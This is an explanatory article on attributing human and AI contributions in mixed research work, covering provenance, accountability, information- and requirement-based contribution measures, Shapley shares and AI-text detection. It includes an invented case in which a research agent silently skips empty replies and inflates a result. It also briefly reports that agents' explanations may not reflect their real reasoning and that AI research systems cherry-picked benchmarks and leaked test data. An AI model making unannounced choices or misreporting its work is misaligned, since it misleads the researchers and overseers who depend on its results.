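# Attributing human and AI contributions in automated research

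## What attribution means when people and AI do research together

In research, attribution is a finding about which person or AI model made a given contribution. It has become hard because much research is now mixed work, meaning a text, program or study that both people and AI models contributed to, and the finished product rarely shows who did what. Readers can infer this from the product itself, look it up in records made during the work, or rely on what the authors declare. Attribution matters most when a result turns out to be false and somebody has to explain why.

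### A wrong number

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests. She gives the question to research agents, which are AI systems that carry out several research steps, such as coding, running experiments and writing, with little human direction. The agents write a test program, send the same 500 harmless requests to the old and new chatbots, and count the refusals. The researcher and the agents then write a paper together. It reports that refusals fell from 100 to 69, a drop of 31%.

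Some months after publication, a reader repeats the test and counts 81 refusals from the new chatbot. The paper defines an empty reply as a refusal, but the program skipped empty replies. The new chatbot gave 12 of them and the old one gave none, so the real drop in refusals is 19%.

"Who did this?" runs together four questions that have different answers here.

An agent drafted the sentence and the researcher rewrote it, so the wording is mostly hers. If we studied the prose closely, it would suggest a human writer, but we would learn nothing about the error.

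The researcher chose the question, but the agent that wrote the program made a choice about the analysis when it added a line of code, which she never looked at, to skip empty replies.

A second agent checked the result by rerunning the program, got 69 again and reported that the result held up. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim (what the paper states), the artefact (what somebody runs) and the verdict (what the tool reports). The second agent's verdict was correct about the artefact, but nobody compared the artefact with the claim. More AI checkers might not have helped, because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other.

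The researcher must presumably answer for the decision to skip the empty replies, since her name is on the paper. The agents can't answer for it. Mo (2026) points out in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that they have no careers or reputations to lose, and that their replies to questions may not reflect how they really reached a result. Still, holding the researcher responsible is slightly uncomfortable, because she had little to do with the decision that went wrong. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) uses the term "unowned judgment" for a claim or decision that AI has shaped and that no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind. The decision to skip the empty replies seems to fit that definition, at least until she accepts responsibility for it.

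### Attribution, provenance, authorship, credit and accountability

People often use these five words as if they were interchangeable.

Provenance is the history of how an item was produced: from what, by whom, when and by which steps. The standard general model is PROV, from the web standards body W3C. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) summarises PROV as describing a history in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the invented case, the figure 69 is an entity and running the program is an activity. The researcher and the AI systems would all count as agents, a broader sense of the word than in "research agent".

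Attribution is a conclusion that someone draws from provenance, and people can dispute it even when the provenance is complete. Suppose the log records every step, including an early message in which the researcher told the agents to "ignore broken outputs". People could still disagree about whether skipping the empty replies was her decision or the agent's, because that depends on whether an empty reply is a broken output.

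Authorship is the formal status of being named under a paper's title, and it traditionally carries both credit and responsibility. Editors decided early on that a tool cannot take responsibility and so cannot be an author. Credit is recognition and any jobs and money that follow from it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that science assigns credit through author order, contribution statements and standard lists of contributor roles. The best known of these lists, CRediT, was made for human contributors and makes no provision for AI models.

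Accountability is an arrangement in which an identified party must explain the work, correct it and bear consequences for it. Accountability and credit can each exist without the other. Ye gives the example of a peer reviewer who submits objections written by a model and could not defend them if asked. That reviewer is formally responsible for judgments that nobody in the process understands. Ye also describes journalists who take full responsibility for a story but don't disclose AI help, because colleagues may see it as laziness and give them less credit.

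Attribution alone doesn't settle accountability. A trace is the stored sequence of an AI agent's messages, tool calls, edits and outputs. Ye argues that traces can provide evidence about responsibility but don't settle it, which seems right. In the invented case, the trace would show that an agent wrote the faulty line, but someone would still have to decide whether the researcher should have read it.

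### How much research AI systems do in 2026

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) grades scientific systems from 0 to 5 by how little people intervene. At level 0 the AI is an ordinary tool that performs the calculations people ask for. At level 3 it chooses and runs experiments on a question that people have set, which is roughly the invented case. At level 5 it finds and pursues important problems without human intervention.

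Everyday use is mostly near the bottom of that scale. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for a Google research project (*AI in Science*, 2026). Nearly half use some form of AI every day, and on average they report saving just under 7 hours a week but spending substantial time verifying the output. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. About a third of the sessions in Claude and nearly half of those in its coding tool were about data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

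The most interesting usage study for attribution is OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When scientists were looking for a direction, they often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific research question, they typically brought the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. So the source of an idea can change from one stage of a project to the next. On average, the scientists followed up on the model's output after about a third of requests. They may have checked the rest outside the chat, which the logs don't record. All three of these studies come from companies that sell the models.

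AI systems now also produce complete studies. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, and writes and reviews the manuscript. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. People still chose the research area and which outputs to submit.

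*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) went further and reported every run. In October 2026, an off-the-shelf coding agent completed five computational studies in a row on a laptop, choosing the research questions itself. Once it started, the only outside inputs were a critique it requested from another model, a review by a third model, and fixed messages telling it to resume after a usage limit. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level.

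The five papers still aren't entirely the work of AI, because Fujimura had revised the agent's instructions over 13 development runs. Small changes in wording went along with large changes in subject. In one run, none of the 15 candidate questions concerned a societal problem. The next version of the instructions dropped the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the 15 candidates then concerned one. Other parts of the instructions changed too, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests how much a person can contribute to a study with no "research input" from people.

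The largest example comes from mathematics. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, nearly all of them the result of a single prompt to a single agent. (Eigner and colleagues give the count as 719.) About 42% of the main results have versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Attribution is fairly easy here because almost everything except the choice of problem came from the model.

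Attribution is harder in the middle of the scale, where most mixed work is. At Anthropic, according to company figures quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development work and does none of it fully autonomously. One label for a whole project also hides differences between its parts. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents a language model for mathematics and search, includes its developers' own ratings of how independently AI worked on each part of the project. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave running experiments and deployment a 4, but the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms only a 2. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) notes that a mostly AI-generated proof may depend on one crucial human step, which is hard to find if the proof is called "AI-proved".

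### Three kinds of evidence

**Inference from the finished work** needs no cooperation from the authors. It includes stylometry, which infers who or what wrote something from measurable features of the writing or code, and detectors, which estimate whether a model produced a passage or line. The method works well on large groups of texts. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, tracked 31 words that language models tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "underscore", in the abstracts of engineering articles. In 2025 they appeared 55.4 times per 10,000 words, compared with the 27.0 predicted from the trend before 2023. Four control words from the same formal register became less common than their trend predicted, so a general shift towards more formal prose doesn't explain the rise. But Cokyasar states that such frequencies cannot label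 any single article, and they would not help attribute the researcher's sentence in the invented case.

**Records made during the work** can contain information that the finished text lacks. Fujimura's agent had to commit its plans before running the experiments that used them, log every call to another model, and list the evidence for each claim. With records like these, the reader who found the wrong number could look up which agent added the faulty line and whether anyone told the researcher. Mo cites a test of two AI research systems in which cherry-picked benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and after-the-fact selection of results were easy to overlook in the final paper, and finding them required the logs and the code.

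One problem is that somebody has to keep the records and release them. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release execution traces or the random seeds (starting values for a program's random choices) that others need to reproduce a run.

**Declarations by the authors** are the easiest evidence to collect, but there are very few of them. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, mostly requiring disclosure. Of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, 76 included a disclosure of AI use. Cokyasar found a higher rate for engineering in 2025, 3.7%, but four in five of those statements came from one publisher. In an August 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, 84% of researchers reported using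 AI tools in their work. Plenty of that use would not call for a statement about writing, but the gap is far too large to conclude from a missing declaration that an author used no AI. A declaration that AI did help is much better evidence, because the author has little reason to invent it.

The different kinds of evidence can also conflict for the same papers. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports on 7,251 medical articles, of which a detector flagged 195. Fifteen articles declared the use of a language model in the writing, and the detector flagged only 6 of them.

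### How to read an accuracy figure

To judge a disagreement like that one needs to know how often a method is wrong, and in which direction. Suppose somebody tests a detector on 1,000 passages of known origin, with these invented results:

| | Flagged as model-written | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Human-written | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

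*Precision* is the share of flagged passages that a model really wrote: 180 / 240 = 0.75. *Recall* is the share of model-written passages that the detector catches: 180 / 200 = 0.90. It is easy to raise either one at the expense of the other. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, for example. The *F1 score* combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low:

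F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written passages that the detector wrongly flags, which here is 60 / 800, or 7.5%. People confuse this with the chance that a flagged passage is human-written, which in the table is 60 / 240, or 25%. That chance depends heavily on the mix of human and model text. If a model had written only 20 of the 1,000 passages, the same detector would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag about 74 human ones, and precision would fall to about 0.20.

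Researchers can estimate a detector's false positive rate outside the laboratory by running it on texts written before generative AI tools were in common use. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) did this with abstracts from Japanese research grants. The classifier flagged 19.2% of the abstracts for 2026 and close to none for 2022, and the few flagged for 2022 were probably false positives.

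*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. It is useful where no answer key exists, for example when two people read the same log and each decide who chose an analysis. Treat the rows and columns of the table as two raters. They agree on 920 passages, or 0.92. But one calls 20% of the passages model-written and the other 24%, so by luck alone they would agree at a rate of 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.656. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually fill:

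kappa = (0.92 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) ≈ 0.77

Judgments about contribution need to be checked with a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as kappa. If 80% of passages are human-written, a rater who calls every passage human-written will be right 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0. When Ding and colleagues had a second person code the research systems they studied, the two coders agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about which files its developers had released.

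The 15 declarations in the medical articles are an unreliable basis for calculating the detector's recall, which would be 6/15, or 0.40. An author who declares help with grammar may have left very little model-written text to find, so some of the 9 unflagged articles may not be misses. Precision can't be calculated, because 189 of the flagged articles carried no declaration and nobody knows how many of those were false alarms.

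## Choosing what to count: words, information, requirements or decisions

How much of a study is human depends on the unit counted. Two people can read the same complete log without making a mistake, and one will report that the paper is 90% human and the other that it is 10% human, because one counted sentences and the other counted decisions. Researchers can score a detector against passages whose origin they know, but they have no such known answer for the human share of a study.

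### Words, lines and sentences

Counting words or lines is easy and takes little judgment once somebody has recorded who wrote what, but the percentage depends on the denominator. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study of experts using an AI assistant to assess climate research, counts sentences in two ways. Retention is the share of the AI's draft that survives, at least in substance, in the experts' version. Intervention is the share of the experts' version that has no counterpart in the AI's draft. The study found high retention and substantial intervention, which can occur together because the two measures have different denominators. If an AI drafts 100 sentences and the experts keep 90 and add 110 of their own, retention is 90% and intervention is 55%.

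A bigger problem is that the person who types the words may not be the person who thought of them. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, compare two students. One types every word of an essay, but a model proposed the central thesis and restructured the key paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the model as a typist. The first essay is entirely human by word count and the second is almost entirely machine-made, but most teachers would probably want something closer to the reverse.

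The same thing happens in research. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) describes a peer reviewer who reads a paper closely, finds that a proof fails in one case and that a baseline used a different learning rate, and asks a model to turn these points into a full review. The model wrote most of the words, but the reviewer evaluated the paper and found the problems. A more extreme case is a scientist who writes an argument in her first language and has a model translate it, since the model then supplies every English word.

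Another weakness of line counts is that they treat all lines as equal. Suppose the test program in the invented case has 400 lines. The line that skips empty replies is only 0.25% of the program, but it moved the headline result from 19% to 31%.

### Information

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, count information instead of words. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these gives a probability for a whole text. The less probable the text, the more information it carries. The measure needs four quantities, where x is what the person typed and y is the finished text:

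- I(y) = −log p(y) is the *self-information* of the text, or how surprising it is to a model that has seen no prompt. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.
- I(y|x) = −log p(y|x) is the *conditional self-information*, or how surprising the same text is once the model has seen the prompt.
- I(x;y) = I(y) − I(y|x) is the *mutual information*, or how much surprise the prompt removes.
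- Human contribution is I(x;y) / I(y), the proportion of the surprise that the prompt removes.

Suppose a text carries 400 bits without the prompt and 100 bits with it. The prompt removes 300 bits, so the human contribution is 300 / 400 = 0.75. If the person had typed only a title and 360 bits remained, the human contribution would be 40 / 400 = 0.10.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had models polish the full text or write new versions from a summary, the title or, except for poems, a subject of a few words. The scores generally fell in that order, as they should. Three annotators then judged which one in each of 1,500 pairs of prompts and outputs contained more human contribution. Their majority verdict matched the measure in 95.93% of pairs.

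That figure is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. The annotators saw only pairs whose measured scores differed by more than 0.1, which excluded the closest calls, and most of the disagreements were in pairs with a gap below 0.2. The instructions also told them to judge human contribution as the ratio of information in the human input to total information in the output, so they confirmed that the formula captures this definition but weren't asked whether the definition is a good one.

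Some of the measure's behaviour suggests that it isn't a good measure of accountability. Xie and colleagues found that the human share falls when a user asks for a longer article from the same title or raises the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. Both results make sense for a proportion of information, but a person who publishes a false claim is just as responsible for it if they asked the model for a longer article.

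Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found more serious problems. They varied only how much of the prompt the evaluating model was given. With one model, the same articles scored 85% human on average when it was given the whole prompt and 15% when it was given only part. They also showed that users can raise the score considerably by adding text to the prompt that contributes nothing to the article's substance. This is possible because the score is an average that weights each stretch of text by how surprising it is, regardless of its importance to the argument.

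A recorded prompt doesn't show who wrote it. One person might work out the claims for a paper and ask a model to polish them, while another pastes in claims from an earlier conversation with a model. The prompt and the finished text can be identical. If the right score is 0.75 for the first person and 0 for the second, any method that uses only the prompt and the text must still give both the same score. The score with the smallest worst-case error is 0.375, which is off by 0.375 in both cases. Amin and colleagues prove that, in general, the worst-case error is at least half of the contribution in dispute, however good the model. Average errors could be much smaller where most people write their own prompts, but that is little help to someone accused of not writing theirs.

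Sharma and colleagues object that I(y) measures surprise to a model that knows nothing about the task, even though every user has to state the task. Their alternative compares a document with what a model writes from the task description alone. It extracts the document's facts, has the model rebuild the document from fewer and fewer of them, and stops when the result is no more surprising to the model than its own unaided attempt. The score is the fraction of facts removed by then. The median score was 0.7 for human-written news articles and 0.0 for model-written ones.

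This is a better baseline, but it also changes what is being measured. Student essays scored lower than news articles, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to the essays containing fewer little-known facts. Someone who works hard and reaches a familiar conclusion without help will get a low score. A replication study that confirms what everyone expected might also score low, even though science needs such studies.

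### Choosing one of eight drafts

All of these information measures work poorly for selection. Suppose the agents in the invented case write eight versions of the results, each with a different rule for handling broken replies, and the researcher picks one. A choice among eight options carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and less if she nearly always takes the first. Three bits is under 1% of 400 bits, and the formula wouldn't count them anyway because her choice is not in the prompt.

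Yet if one version reports a drop of 19% and another a drop of 31%, her choice determines the paper's finding. It can even lead the paper to report an effect that doesn't exist. If the new training method had no effect, and each of the eight analyses had an independent 5% chance of showing one by luck, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real figure would probably be lower, but 3 bits still greatly understates the contribution of a researcher who picks the most striking draft.

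Xie and colleagues accept part of this. They note that selecting and editing AI output may be significant creative input, and that informational contribution shouldn't be equated with creativity. But I think the problem goes beyond creativity.

The number of bits in a choice depends on how many alternatives it rules out, not on how much it changes the outcome, so an important choice can contain few bits. For example, deciding whether to publish at all is a one-bit choice.

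### Requirements

Kim and colleagues try to count something closer to decisions. Their system, CoTrace, uses language models to read the log of a conversation and work out who shaped its goals. A goal consists of an outcome, which is the thing the conversation aims to produce, and a set of requirements, which are conditions that a reader can check with a yes or no. "A test of the new chatbot" would be an outcome, and "count empty replies as refusals" would be a requirement. CoTrace works in four steps:

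1. A model splits each message into small actions, such as asking, suggesting or providing code, and links each action to an outcome. It labels the action as *shaping* (proposing goals, ideas or constraints), *executing* (producing what somebody asked for) or other.
2. For each outcome, a model lists the requirements and tracks which actions created, revised or deleted them.
3. A model scores how strongly each action influenced each requirement. Direct influence, such as stating or tightening the requirement, gets 4 or 5. Indirect influence, such as a question or a draft that prompts the other party to think of it, gets 1 to 3. Unrelated actions get 0.
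4. The system adds up the scores.

The formula for the last step is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where I(a → r) is the influence of action a on requirement r, and the sum covers all the actions by speaker p in role ρ. Adding M over all the requirements of an outcome gives each speaker's total for shaping and for executing.

Suppose the researcher mentions that some replies are empty (indirect, 2). The agent proposes counting them as refusals (direct, 5), and she tells it to treat replies that contain only spaces the same way (direct, 4). She has 6 points and the agent has 5, so she gets 55% of the credit for shaping this requirement, although the agent proposed it. Because the scores add up over actions, another message from her about it could raise her share further.

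Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 publicly shared conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models accounted for 11–26% of goal-shaping and 96–99% of execution, depending on the type of task. So the same conversations look mostly human or almost entirely machine-made, depending on whether one counts shaping or execution. The models' share of shaping was small for overall goals and larger for specific requirements. In data analysis, models overtook users in generating requirements as the conversations went on. This matters for research because an error can easily come from a specific requirement. The conversations involved older chatbots, such as GPT-4o, and the shares may have changed since.

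The comparison with agents is harder to interpret. In chat, models created 47% of the requirements in data analysis, 33% in academic writing and 38% in planning. In separate logs of people working with autonomous agents, the figures were 6%, 5% and 18%. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents act with more autonomy but take less initiative in shaping goals.

Another explanation is that agents make as many choices but don't announce them. CoTrace counts only goals that somebody states in the conversation. In simulations where models played both user and assistant, making the assistant send a message before each tool call raised its share of requirements from 24.5% to 42.9%. The extra messages may have led it to propose more, or they may have revealed choices it would otherwise have made silently, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. But the instructions for extracting requirements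 explicitly exclude implementation methods and one-off decisions, so an agent that silently skips empty replies would get no credit or blame for that choice.

The scores also depend on which model analyzes the conversations. One of the CoTrace researchers checked samples of the goals, requirements and influence labels and found between 92% and 97% of them correct. When other models did the extraction, the actions behind matched requirements overlapped with the original model's by 70% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet but only 28% for a small Llama model. However, when Claude scored the same requirements as the original judge, it ranked the users' shaping contributions similarly (a correlation of 0.84). CoTrace therefore seems safer for comparing conversations than for giving a percentage for a single one.

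Ten people then tried CoTrace on their own conversations. Working in pairs, they planned one trip with a model and another with each other. They then rated their own and the model's contributions on a 5-point scale, before and after seeing the analysis. Ratings of their own execution fell by 1.8 points on average, and nine of the ten said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. This was a small group of frequent AI users on a familiar task, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that seeing CoTrace's numbers may have anchored the second ratings. One participant, whom CoTrace credited with doing nothing, raised the same problem as the eight-drafts example, objecting that the analysis had missed "the cognitive work of choosing" between the model's suggestions.

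In a smaller trial, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used CoTrace to review the logs of two students. The assistants saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave the first student a mark of 0 and the other left the mark at 100.

### Shares that don't add up

A more direct way to measure a contribution is to ask what would have happened without it, which gives its *counterfactual share*. Suppose a study would be worth 100 points if a researcher and an agent did it together, 20 if she worked alone and 40 if the agent did. The study loses 60 points without her and 80 without the agent, so their shares add up to 140%.

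The arithmetic is correct. Part of the value exists only because both took part, and removing either contributor destroys all of that part, so it counts twice. The opposite happens when contributors duplicate each other's work. If either of two checkers alone would have caught an error, removing one changes nothing, so both get a share of zero.

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, give an example of 35 cases of disease, 21 of which needed both smoking and asbestos. Removing smoking would have prevented 30 cases (86%), and removing asbestos would have prevented 25 (71%, though the article prints 61%, apparently by mistake). These add up to 55 prevented cases out of 35 because the 21 cases that needed both are counted twice. One remedy, which *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* adopts,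 is to give weights to combinations of causes instead of single causes, so that the weights sum to 100%. The equivalent for a research paper would be to report joint work as joint.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, make the related point that how strong a cause appears to be depends on how common its complementary causes are. Access to a capable agent may determine who gets a result when few laboratories have one, but once they all do, the choice of question is more likely to make the difference. A researcher's counterfactual share can therefore change over time even if she does the same work.

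The *Shapley value*, from game theory, makes the shares add up to the total. *Compositional RL* (2026) describes it as adding contributors one at a time, recording how much each adds, and averaging over every possible order. In the example, the researcher adds 20 points if she comes first and 60 if she comes second, so her share is the average, 40. The agent adds 40 or 80, so its share is 60, and the two shares sum to 100. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the whole, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor who never changes the outcome gets nothing, and when separate problems are combined, each contributor's share is the sum of their shares in those problems.

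These conditions are reasonable for dividing money but work less well for blame. In the invented case, the coding agent could have avoided the error by following the definition, the checking agent could have caught it by comparing the program with the paper, and the researcher could have caught it by reading the code. Each could have prevented the whole error, so each has a counterfactual share of 100%, and the shares total 300%. The Shapley value gives each of them a third, even though the coding agent wrote the line and only the researcher is a person with her name on the paper.

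Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found another problem. They define blame by how much better a team would have done if some of its members had acted as well as possible. Under this definition, an agent's Shapley share of the blame can rise when its performance improves. For example, an agent might switch to code that works slightly better but still has faults that no colleague could make up for. The team does better, but the agent is now responsible for more of the shortfall. That may be fair, but it gives the agent a reason not to improve. Their proposed alternative avoids this by leaving some of the blame unassigned.

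Researchers can test what would have happened without an AI agent by removing it and rerunning the work, but Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that this takes a lot of computation and gives unstable results. Each removal changes what the later agents read, and even the same agents may answer differently on a second run. The number of possible groups of agents also doubles with every agent added.

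Jiang and colleagues use a single run. A language model traces which statements in the log support the final answer, and when a point needs several agents, the method splits the credit equally among them. On a medical question-answering task with three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than calculating the Shapley value in full and ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.81). Jiang and colleagues don't claim that there is one correct map of which statements support which. When a person and an AI work together, the person's part can only be studied from a single run, because a researcher can't repeat the work without remembering the first attempt.

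### Which unit for which question

| Question | What to count | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote this wording? | Words, lines or sentences | Who supplied the ideas |
| How far did the prompt determine the text? | Information, as in Xie and colleagues | Selection, and who wrote the prompt |
| Does the text add anything a model wouldn't have written unaided? | Content beyond the model's own attempt | Sound but unsurprising human work |
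| Who decided what the work had to do? | Requirements, as in CoTrace | Choices that nobody stated |
| How should people divide credit or payment? | Shapley shares | Duties, and anything nobody can rerun |
| Who has to explain an error? | Decisions that changed the result | Decisions that left no record |

A count of decisions needs a rule about which ones matter, or it will have the same problem as a count of lines. A workable rule is to include a decision if a reasonable alternative would have changed the paper's conclusion. In the invented case, this rule includes the definition of a refusal and the line that skips empty replies, but not the layout of the charts. Alternatives are often easy to test for decisions about the analysis, because somebody can change the line and rerun the program, but they are much harder to test for the choice of research question.

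For accountability, a list of these decisions is more useful than a percentage. If the researcher made nine of the ten decisions and an agent made the one that was wrong, a reader would learn nothing about the error from "90% human". Contributor-role lists don't help much either, since "software" or "formal analysis" covers hundreds of choices. Ye suggests that institutions decide in advance which judgments a person must be able to explain, endorse, defend and correct. This wouldn't require a record of every prompt. For the paper on refusals, one such judgment would be which replies to leave out of the count, and the researcher would have had to look at the line that excludes them before taking responsibility for that judgment.

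## Finding the model-written parts of a finished text or program

Often nobody recorded the decisions behind a study, and the reader has only the finished paper or program. The reader can estimate from it which words a model wrote, but not who thought of the ideas. Current detectors identify model-written text fairly well when the model wrote one long passage. They do much worse when a person and a model alternate every sentence or two, when a person has edited the model's text, or when the text is code.

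### Scoring how predictable each word is

Language models mostly pick likely words, so their text tends to be more predictable than human text. A detector can measure this predictability by computing the probability that a language model, called the *reference model*, gives to each token in the text.

A raw probability is misleading because some places in a text are hard to predict whoever is writing, such as the first mention of a name. Fast-DetectGPT, one of the best known methods, therefore subtracts what the reference model expects at that place. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, give its score for a passage of n tokens. In simplified form, it is

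score = (1/n) Σ [log p(actual token) − expected log p at that place]

Suppose a text begins "The new method produced a" and the reference model gives the next word a probability of 0.6 for "significant", 0.3 for "large" and 0.1 for "whopping". The natural logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and their probability-weighted average is −0.90. A word's score is its logarithm minus this average, so "significant" scores 0.39 and "whopping" scores −1.40. A long text drawn from the reference model's own probabilities would average about 0, and human text usually scores lower.

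A single word is very weak evidence that a model wrote it, because people and models both use words such as "significant". Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen model-written token scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. For individual tokens in stories, news and essays, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

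Averaging the score over the whole document removes most of the noise, but the result doesn't show where the model's text is. Lu and colleagues instead average over a window around each token, giving the nearest tokens the most weight. Their method widens each token's window until the average is no longer statistically compatible with those from the narrower windows, which suggests that the window now includes text by the other writer.

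The smoothing raised the AUC considerably. On mixed texts made with three commercial models from Google, xAI and Anthropic, the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.89. The smoothing also needs no labelled examples of mixed text, which are hard to collect.

### Training a detector on labelled examples

A developer can train a classifier on texts of known origin instead of choosing a formula in advance. Some classifiers use stylistic features that a person can name and check. *DAMASHA* (Sai Teja, Siva Gopala Krishna and colleagues, 2025) uses predictability, parts of speech, punctuation density, variety of vocabulary and readability. Other developers further train an existing language model, such as DeBERTa, to separate human-written from model-written text without specifying which features to use.

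Neighbouring words usually have the same writer, so *sequence labelling* chooses the labels for all the words or sentences of a text together. One human-looking word in the middle of a model-written paragraph then doesn't get labelled as human-written.

Sai Teja and colleagues combined their stylistic features with sequence labelling. They tested the system on a large collection of mixed texts, most of which contained deliberate misspellings, invisible characters or similar changes. The best version labelled 98.28% of tokens correctly but found only 45.7% of the model-written passages, even under a loose scoring rule. The rule counted a passage as found if at least 30% of the tokens in either the predicted or the true passage were in both.

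Missed short passages could explain the gap. Suppose a 500-word text has two model-written passages, one of 200 words and one of 9. A detector that finds only the long passage labels 491 words correctly, or 98.2%, but misses half of the passages. The share of passages found is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a model wrote a particular sentence.

The stylistic features contributed little. Without them, the system still found 42% of the passages. They may be most useful for explaining results, because the system can highlight the words that most influenced each one.

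*HACo-Det* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on 11,200 human-written news articles, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, with an average length of about 3,900 words. Su and colleagues had one of four models paraphrase several runs of sentences in each text, rewriting 36% of the average text. They adapted seven existing detectors to label each word, and also scored them by sentence.

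Each F1 score here is the average of the scores for human text and model text, so random guessing gets 0.433 by word and 0.497 by sentence. Detectors that use formulas like the one above averaged 0.462, about the same as guessing. After training on the dataset, DeBERTa scored 0.831 by word and 0.966 by sentence.

DeBERTa performed fairly well on subjects it hadn't seen in training. Its sentence score stayed above 0.90 when Su and colleagues left one of the four kinds of text out of training and tested on it. Changes in how people and models had worked together were a larger problem, and DeBERTa's performance carried over poorly between HACo-Det and another benchmark that produced its mixed texts differently. This limits its practical use, because someone checking a suspicious paper doesn't know in advance how its writer worked.

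Su and colleagues also tested whether detectors could estimate the overall share of model text in a document. DeBERTa was off by less than 2 percentage points on average. DetectGPT, an older method, was off by only 10.7 points when it classified text sentence by sentence, even though its F1 score was worse than guessing. An estimate that about a third of a paper is model-written can be close to correct even when the detector has flagged mostly the wrong sentences.

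### Working a passage through change-point detection

Li, Zhu and colleagues treat the problem as *change-point detection*, which statisticians have long studied in data collected over time, for example to find the day a machine began to overheat. They score each sentence and look for the place where the average score changes.

This example uses six sentences from a draft of the invented paper on refusals. The researcher wrote the first three, and a model wrote the rest. The scores are also invented, and a higher score means more model-like text.

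| | Sentence | Writer | Score | Strength of a boundary after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We sent 500 harmless requests to each chatbot. | Human | −0.8 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Most came from our own helpdesk, hence all the questions about parking. | Human | −1.4 | 1.39 |
| 3 | We counted an empty reply as a refusal. | Human | −0.2 | 1.22 |
| 4 | The results demonstrate a substantial improvement in helpfulness. | Model | 0.3 | 0.78 |
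| 5 | This improvement was consistent across all categories of requests. | Model | −0.1 | 0.77 |
| 6 | These findings underscore the potential of the new training method. | Model | 0.4 | |

The last column comes from the CUSUM statistic. For a boundary after sentence t in a passage of n sentences, it is

C(t) = √(t(n − t)/n) × |average of the first t scores − average of the rest|

The first two scores average −1.1 and the last four average 0.1, a difference of 1.2. The square root is √(2 × 4/6) = 1.15, so C(2) = 1.39. The square root is smaller for splits near the ends of the passage, so one odd sentence there is less likely to create a boundary.

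Suppose the threshold for accepting a boundary is 1. The strongest candidate, after sentence 2, exceeds it, so the method puts a boundary there and then searches each side separately. The strongest candidate is 0.42 within the first two sentences and 0.35 within the last four. Both are below the threshold, so the search stops. The method then labels the part with the higher score as model-written.

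The detector correctly found one change of writer but placed it one sentence too early. Sentence 3 is short and plain, and a model could easily have written it. The mistake is small by word count, but the detector has attributed to the model the definition that the program failed to follow.

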